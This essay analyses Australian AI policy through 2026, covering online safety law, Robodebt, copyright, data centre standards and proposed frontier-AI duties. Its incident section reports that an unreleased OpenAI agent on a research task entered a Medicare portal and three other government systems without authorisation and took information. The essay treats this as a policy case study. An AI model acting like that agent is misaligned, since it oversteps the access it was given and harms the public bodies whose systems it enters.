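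The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if he wins in 2028. The American ambassador, David Brat, objected that vaguely defined harms and very large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. The objection has some force, since a company facing a fine of 5% of revenue will tend to remove doubtful material. Nobody can know yet how much lawful speech platforms would remove, because that depends on how the Commissioner and the courts read the definitions.

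The timing is also uncertain. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would bring in the takedown powers the day after royal assent and the duty 12 months later. If the final Act kept that timetable, the duty starts in late 2027. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) notes that under the draft the new regime would replace existing industry codes and standards. eSafety would then lose the specific rules it has used against nudify services and chatbots, and would have to rely on a more general obligation to get similar results.

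### Automated decisions and the Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, Australia's worst experience of automated government, did not use AI. The Coalition government ran the debt-recovery scheme from 2015 to 2019. It compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income on their tax records. Welfare entitlements depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records did not show when in the year people had earned the money. The scheme therefore divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as each person's income for every fortnight.

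Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year. She earns nothing and correctly receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, an income of $1,000 would have reduced her benefit by $450, to $150. The calculation therefore produces an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights and a debt of $5,850, although she actually owes nothing.

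People like her had to produce payslips that could be several years old to clear the debt. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had asserted at least $1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

This history raises doubts about relying on existing laws. Social security law did not allow the averaging, and government lawyers had warned about it in 2014, before the scheme began. The scheme still ran for years because the people it harmed had to discover the error and prove it themselves.

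Albanese's government set up a royal commission, which reported in July 2023. The commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services (Recommendation 17.1). Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how they used automation, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness and fairness (Recommendation 17.2).

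The government accepted both. In March 2026 it told the Senate that it was still developing the framework. It promised safeguards and transparency in technology-neutral terms, which makes sense because a law limited to AI would not have covered Robodebt, but it did not name a body to do the auditing. In July 2026 the government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* again listed the framework, which would cover only federal agencies, as something to develop.

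In 2024 Parliament added a separate duty to the Privacy Act, which starts on 10 December 2026 and applies to companies as well. Organisations that the Act covers must state in their privacy policies which kinds of decisions affecting people's rights or interests they substantially automate, and which kinds of personal information they use in those decisions. The retailer that screens CVs with software must therefore put a general statement on its website, but this duty does not require it to tell a particular applicant that software rejected her, or why.

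In its 2022 report, a review of the Privacy Act had proposed a stronger measure, a right to ask for meaningful information about how an organisation had reached a substantially automated decision. The government said in March 2026 that it was considering this in its work on the framework for agencies. Dundas Lawyers' *Office of AI announced by Federal Government* records that the government released a draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill for consultation on 31 August. The bill would amend the Act's core principles for handling personal data.

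### Copyright and AI training

Developers train language models by copying enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. American companies defend this as "fair use", a flexible exception in American law. Australia has only narrower exceptions for purposes such as study, criticism and news reporting, and none clearly covers commercial AI training. A text and data mining exception would let developers copy works to train models without asking or paying.

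Technology companies argued throughout 2025 for a copyright exception for training AI models. Scott Farquhar, a founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, said in July that changing the law could bring billions of dollars in foreign investment. Supporters also argued that a model learns patterns from a book and does not compete with it, and that nobody could negotiate separately with the owner of every page on the internet. In its August interim report, the Productivity Commission asked for views on an exception. Writers, musicians and publishers replied that it would take away their only bargaining power just as licensing deals were beginning to appear.

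In October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. The Commission also retreated, advising the government in its final report to watch the licensing market for three years before considering any change. The government's decision left the law unchanged, including the need for permission, and moved the discussion to licensing, the copyright status of AI output, and a possible small claims forum for creators who cannot afford a court case.

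Albanese went further in his July 2026 speech on AI, promising that the law would spell out artists' ownership and control of their work, including control over its price. He called "anything less" theft. Dundas Lawyers point out that he released no legal model. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, describes the government as still consulting on whether new legislation is needed and in what form.

Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future* sets out three possible systems. Each owner could negotiate directly with developers, a collecting society could bargain for many owners at once, or Parliament could create a statutory licence that lets developers use the works but requires them to pay. A statutory licence would be the easiest to run at the scale AI training needs, but it fits Albanese's promise badly because artists could not refuse and so would not control their work.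 Direct negotiation fits the promise best but would probably be the slowest. Corrs also sees a tension between the promise and Albanese's wish for Australian-made AI, which would need large amounts of Australian training data.

Where a model is trained may matter more than any of this, because copyright law generally applies where the copying happens, and the companies that build frontier models mostly train them overseas. Australian law covers an Australian start-up that copies novels in Sydney, but mostly not an American company that copies the same novels in Virginia. Unless the new law attaches conditions to selling or running a model in Australia, it could restrict local developers much more than the foreign companies Albanese had in mind.

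### The government's own use of AI

Governments control their own offices more directly, and they acted earlier on AI there. In June 2024 federal, state and territory ministers agreed on a national framework for the assurance of AI in government. It sets out practices for applying Australia's voluntary AI ethics principles, such as naming the person responsible for a system, checking its data and writing safeguards into supplier contracts. Each government applies the framework in its own way.

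Federal agencies have had firmer rules on AI since 1 September 2024, when a Digital Transformation Agency policy took effect. It gave each agency 90 days to name an accountable official and six months to publish a statement on how it used AI. An update in December 2025 added impact assessments and an internal register of uses. The policy is mandatory for most agencies but excludes Defence and the intelligence agencies. It is an administrative rule, not a statute, and agencies largely assess themselves.

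On 4 February 2025 the Department of Home Affairs directed federal agencies to remove DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had become popular weeks earlier, from their systems and devices. The department cited the amount of data the service collected and the risk that a foreign government could demand access to it. Private citizens and businesses could still use the chatbot.

At the same time, ministers wanted public servants to use AI much more. The government launched GovAI, a secure Australian-based hosting service, in July 2025, and its plan in November added GovAI Chat, a chatbot built for the public service. Government-run tools reduce the chance that staff will paste confidential files into a public website. They don't help a citizen affected by a wrong decision, who would need the legal framework the government has yet to produce.

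### Elections, schools, health, work and defence

In several other areas the government has relied on guidance, on older regulators or on the states.

| Area | Main measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and deepfakes | Electoral Communications Bill, to bar misleading campaign material and require labels on digitally altered material | 2024 | Lapsed at the 2025 election; no replacement by March 2026 |
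| Schools | Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools | December 2023 | Guidance, in use |
| Health care | Review of health law and AI; existing medical device rules | July 2025 (review) | Review complete; device rules in force |
| Workplaces | New South Wales law on digital work systems; Safe Work Australia guidance | 2026 | State law passed; national guidance only |
| Military AI | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | November 2023 | Australia endorses it; not binding |
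| Cyber security | Australian Signals Directorate, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | January 2024 | Advice only |

The New South Wales law is the most demanding of these new measures. The NSW Government's *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age* explains that work demands must be safe whether they come from a person or an algorithm, which matters most to delivery riders and warehouse staff who take instructions from an app. Union officials with entry permits can inspect a system that sets these demands on 48 hours' notice. In July 2026, the federal employment department found no broad upheaval in the labour market, and the law firm Corrs thinks new federal workplace law is unlikely soon.

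### Harms outside these laws

Election deepfakes remain an obvious gap in the law. In 2024 Senator David Pocock published fake videos of Albanese and the then opposition leader, Peter Dutton, announcing a ban on gambling advertising, to show that such videos were legal. A government taskforce concluded that AI did not interfere with the running of the 2025 election and probably did not affect trust in the result. But that finding covers only one election, the labelling bill has lapsed, and the 2024 criminal offence covers only sexual material. Pocock's own bill would cover realistic deepfakes of any kind, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025*.

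The digital duty of care may not help much here either. UTS (2026) thought the September draft was unlikely in practice to cover risks to democracy, electoral integrity, media freedom or fundamental rights, all of which are central to the European Union's equivalent law. Later amendments widened the definition of harm, but the AI amendments dealt mainly with fake nudes and children's attachment to chatbots.

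In July 2026 ministers promised only to "examine options" on two newer gaps in consumer law: surveillance pricing, where a shop uses data about a customer to set that person's price, and software agents that buy things on someone's behalf.

Safety campaigners such as Good Ancestors worry most about catastrophic misuse, for example a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Criminal law applies to the person who makes the weapon. eSafety's codes require online services to act against child abuse and pro-terror material, but in early December 2026 no Australian law specifically required the developer of a frontier model to check before release whether it could help with catastrophic misuse.

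## The return to binding rules, July to December 2026

In early July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, signalled that the government was considering new powers to regulate AI. According to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), he distinguished the everyday harms that come with wider use of AI from frontier risks, which could create entirely new kinds of harm. Albanese's speech the following week was mainly about the data centres that train and run AI.

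### Albanese's speech of 15 July

Albanese gave his fullest statement on AI in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney. He said no government could "turn back the clock, or press pause", and that he did not want one to. He argued that if Australia stopped, it would lose the benefits and still be exposed to risks created elsewhere. That is a good argument against Australia pausing alone, since nearly all frontier models come from overseas. It does not apply to a joint pause by several countries, which some people want and he did not discuss.

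He then argued that Australia had bargaining power. AI needs land, energy and computing power, so the government could set conditions for companies that want to build in Australia. He said it had to do this before they built, because it could not reopen negotiations afterwards. But a company that runs its models in Texas and sells them to Australians over the internet needs no Australian land, so conditions on data centres would give the government no say over how it tests those models.

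He compared AI mainly with social media. When he announced a minimum age of 16 for accounts in September 2024, critics said it was too late and too hard. By his count, more than 20 countries had since adopted limits or were doing so. He asked his audience to imagine that the world had acted a decade earlier, and said governments now had that chance with AI. His argument for acting early is reasonable, but it also counts against his own government, which proposed binding duties for AI in 2024 and dropped them in 2025.

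Albanese also said that "the real issues AI presents are not technical ones". He called them economic, legal and social, and also moral and spiritual, citing Pope Leo's first encyclical. His point was that people don't need to be experts to have a stake in AI, but his statement is incomplete as a description of the risks. Developers cannot yet reliably stop a model from pursuing a task in ways they did not intend, and that is a technical problem whatever the law requires. An OpenAI model had behaved this way on Australian government websites four weeks before the speech, though the government did not yet know about it.

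He said little about the safety of frontier models. He mentioned propaganda by extremists and foreign states, the risks chatbots pose to children, and AI in defence, but not the AI Safety Institute or model testing. He also said it was not his goal "to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because that could drive investment away. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement a "significant policy pivot", which was true for data centres. For the companies that build frontier models, the main new element was his promise on copyright.

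### Data centres and the Office of AI

In March 2026 the government had published expectations for large data centres. The Australian Standards for AI would turn them into law, with a bill planned for early 2027. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, a media release issued with the speech, promised "clear rules for large data centres". Between them, the speech and the release set out the main duties. The next large data centres would have to:

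- underwrite new power generation that at least matches their own consumption
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid
- cut their power use when the grid needs it
- use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure

Underwriting a power station means guaranteeing its income, usually by agreeing to buy its output, so that a lender will finance it. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts day and night, or 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need a capacity of 400 megawatts to produce the same amount. The farm would match the data centre's use over the year, but the data centre would still draw power from other sources every night. Albanese therefore also wanted new "firming", meaning batteries or other supply that covers such gaps. How well the duty protects households from higher bills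 will depend partly on whether the government compares supply and use over a year or over much shorter periods.

On the same day, Albanese created the Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) to design the standards and coordinate the work of ministers. He conceded that the government had so far dealt with AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". The office also has to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to PM&C's *Office of AI*, so it must write rules for AI companies while trying to attract them. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors had warned the Senate in 2024 about a similar conflict between promoting AI and making it safe.

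The Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that the office would have no statutory powers, and dismissed it as "a single door in his office", SBS reported. The office can indeed coordinate but not enforce. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, complained of "more bureaucracy" that would hinder AI adoption. The government answered that one national framework would speed up approvals. Another critic told SBS that data centres would take capacity from renewable energy projects and new homes. The research centre ADM+S called the plan a good starting point but wanted much more work on risks such as deepfakes, propaganda and unsafe health apps.

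Later in July, ministers released the separate statement on safety that they had promised. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* listed five priorities, none of them specifically about frontier models: the digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer law and a framework for automated decisions.

The states share control over data centre approvals, so Albanese said he would seek the premiers' agreement at National Cabinet in August. The following month the government opened a public consultation on the standards and set out the proposed requirements in PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026). The paper said the standards would complement state planning approvals, which would remain in place. Besides the duties on energy and water, it proposed that data centres consult local communities and contribute to training. Companies that train AI models in Australia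 would also have to invest in local skills and research and support creative workers.

The consultation paper treated safety mainly as a reason to attract AI training. In it, the government argued that training would benefit Australia's security and safety, and that the country could not do without data centre investment. It said the standards would operate alongside the safety priorities from July. Up to this point, neither required independent testing of frontier models.

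### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took information without authorisation, and that information has since become public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government says in PM&C's *Terms of Reference* that an unreleased OpenAI model engaged in "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". Misaligned behaviour conflicts with what an AI system's developers intended.

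The agent also reached three other government systems, according to reporting by The Guardian summarised in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had not obtained anyone's personal details. He called the direct effects minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

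OpenAI learned of the incident in August and told the government in mid-September, The Guardian reported. It sent a five-paragraph email, written with the help of AI, to a public inbox. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long. On 24 September the government published the terms of a rapid review, led by the prime minister's department. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and admitted that it "should have handled our response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI.

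OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn what its agent had done, and then between two and six weeks to report it, depending on when in August it found out. The government was angry mostly about the delay in reporting, although the delay in finding out was longer.

ABC News reported that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but The Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. When a journalist asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

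Hacking offences generally require a person who knows that they lack permission. OpenAI said the incident was unintentional, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a legal person. Tony Burke, the home affairs and cyber security minister, compared this to an excuse about a gun, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Taylor (2026) reported in *Humans or robots?* on 23 November that lawyers were still discussing who should be responsible.

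### The plan of 10 November

Albanese announced binding duties for frontier AI companies on 10 November, along with a regulator to enforce them. The government would add both to the bill already planned for early 2027. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed six duties. In plain words, a company would have to:

1. Keep security controls in place at every stage of developing and deploying a model.
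2. Identify and reduce major risks from its models.
3. Tell the government quickly about incidents, including misaligned behaviour.
4. Allow independent assessment of its models.
5. Maintain and publish its safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The duties would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever its data centres are. They would partly close the gap in rules for AI developers that the industry department found in 2024. But the plan is much narrower than the guardrails proposed that year. A firm that sells CV-screening software would have no new duties unless it also built frontier models. The government has described frontier models only in general terms, so a borderline company could not tell whether the law would cover it.

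The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refused them or broke the other duties. The institute has worked with frontier companies under voluntary agreements. With the regulator's backing, it could insist on access, and a finding that a model deceived its testers could lead to enforcement. The institute would also need enough skilled people. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" On a budget of about $7.5 million a year, the institute may struggle to test every major model.

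The government also published the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it kept the full report secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Outsiders cannot check this, and there is some reason to doubt it, since the government first heard about the June breach from OpenAI.

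Several of the recommendations are only to consider or explore an idea. Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. Albanese has gone further by making prompt notification one of the six duties. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for developers and others who report incidents and near misses. It cites Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information that companies share about cyber incidents.

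Recommendation 8 is that departments consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the new rules, and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. A developer would commit this offence if its AI model caused harm and it had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop it. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, under which a company is liable for bribes paid by people working for it unless it had adequate procedures to stop them.

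Recommendations 4 and 8 partly conflict. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to report as little as possible, while strong protection for its reports could make it harder to prosecute. Air safety investigators face the same problem, and many countries deal with it by limiting the use of investigators' findings in court. The government has not said how it would balance the two recommendations.

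### How the duties would have applied in June

Albanese did not say whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. The six duties give a partial answer.

OpenAI's agent ran on a model the company had not released, so rules that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it. The first duty also covers development, so OpenAI would have needed controls on what the agent could do during internal use. It would also have had to consider beforehand whether an agent doing research online might enter systems without permission. Independent assessment would have helped only if the institute had tested the model before OpenAI let it use the internet. The government has not said whether assessors would see models that early.

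The effect of the reporting duty depends on the length of the deadline and when it starts to run. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If OpenAI had learned of the breach on 1 August, a similar Australian law would have required a report by 16 August, about a month before the real one. If it had learned on 31 August, the report would have been due in mid-September, when the government actually heard. A shorter deadline would help, but it would not have affected the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten that period, the law would have to require companies to monitor their own agents closely, perhaps as part of the security controls.

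With a regulator and a set procedure, a report would at least have gone to the right place. An email to a public inbox would no longer have counted as notice, and the company could have faced a penalty for late reporting whether or not the breach itself was a crime.

It is less clear that the "failure to prevent" offence would have applied. A court would have to decide whether taking statistics from a public website was "harmful conduct" when the direct effects were minor, and what precautions were reasonable against an incident that ABC News described as the first of its type.

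### The "first mover" claim

The European Union and California already had rules covering most of the six duties when Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space". Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. As of early December 2026, Australia's Parliament had not yet considered a bill containing the planned duties.

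Australia could still be first in some narrower respects. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside it. A duty to report misaligned behaviour before it does serious damage would cover more incidents, and such reports are especially useful because they give regulators a warning. The criminal offence, which the government has promised only to consider, would also make Australia the first country to hold AI companies liable on those terms, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

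### Penalties and investment

OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, which meant attracting the computing power used to train models. She named copyright licensing arrangements as the first barrier, which puts her at odds with Albanese's promise to artists. Her claim about the regulator seems too strong, because the duties depend on companies wanting Australian customers, but she may be right that a company with billions of dollars of equipment in Australia would be more reluctant to leave.

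Marles defended the policy of attracting companies while regulating them. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that he called AI "not a technology that we can run away from" and argued that independent assessment would make models more secure while leaving room for innovation.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that fines would work, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He wanted the people who run them to be criminally liable. The suggested offence would apply to the company, so it would not meet his demand unless Parliament extended it to executives.

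The size of the fines was undecided. Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, suggested the digital duty of care as a guide, according to The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026). Its maximum penalty was then $109.2 million, while technology companies have paid around $2 billion for breaches of European data protection law. Shen also warned that very large fines could put off investors, and that companies could abandon Australia's small market more easily than Europe's. Two weeks later, Parliament raised the duty of care's maximum penalty to 5% of global revenue. If ministers follow her suggestion, frontier companies could face far larger fines than she was discussing.
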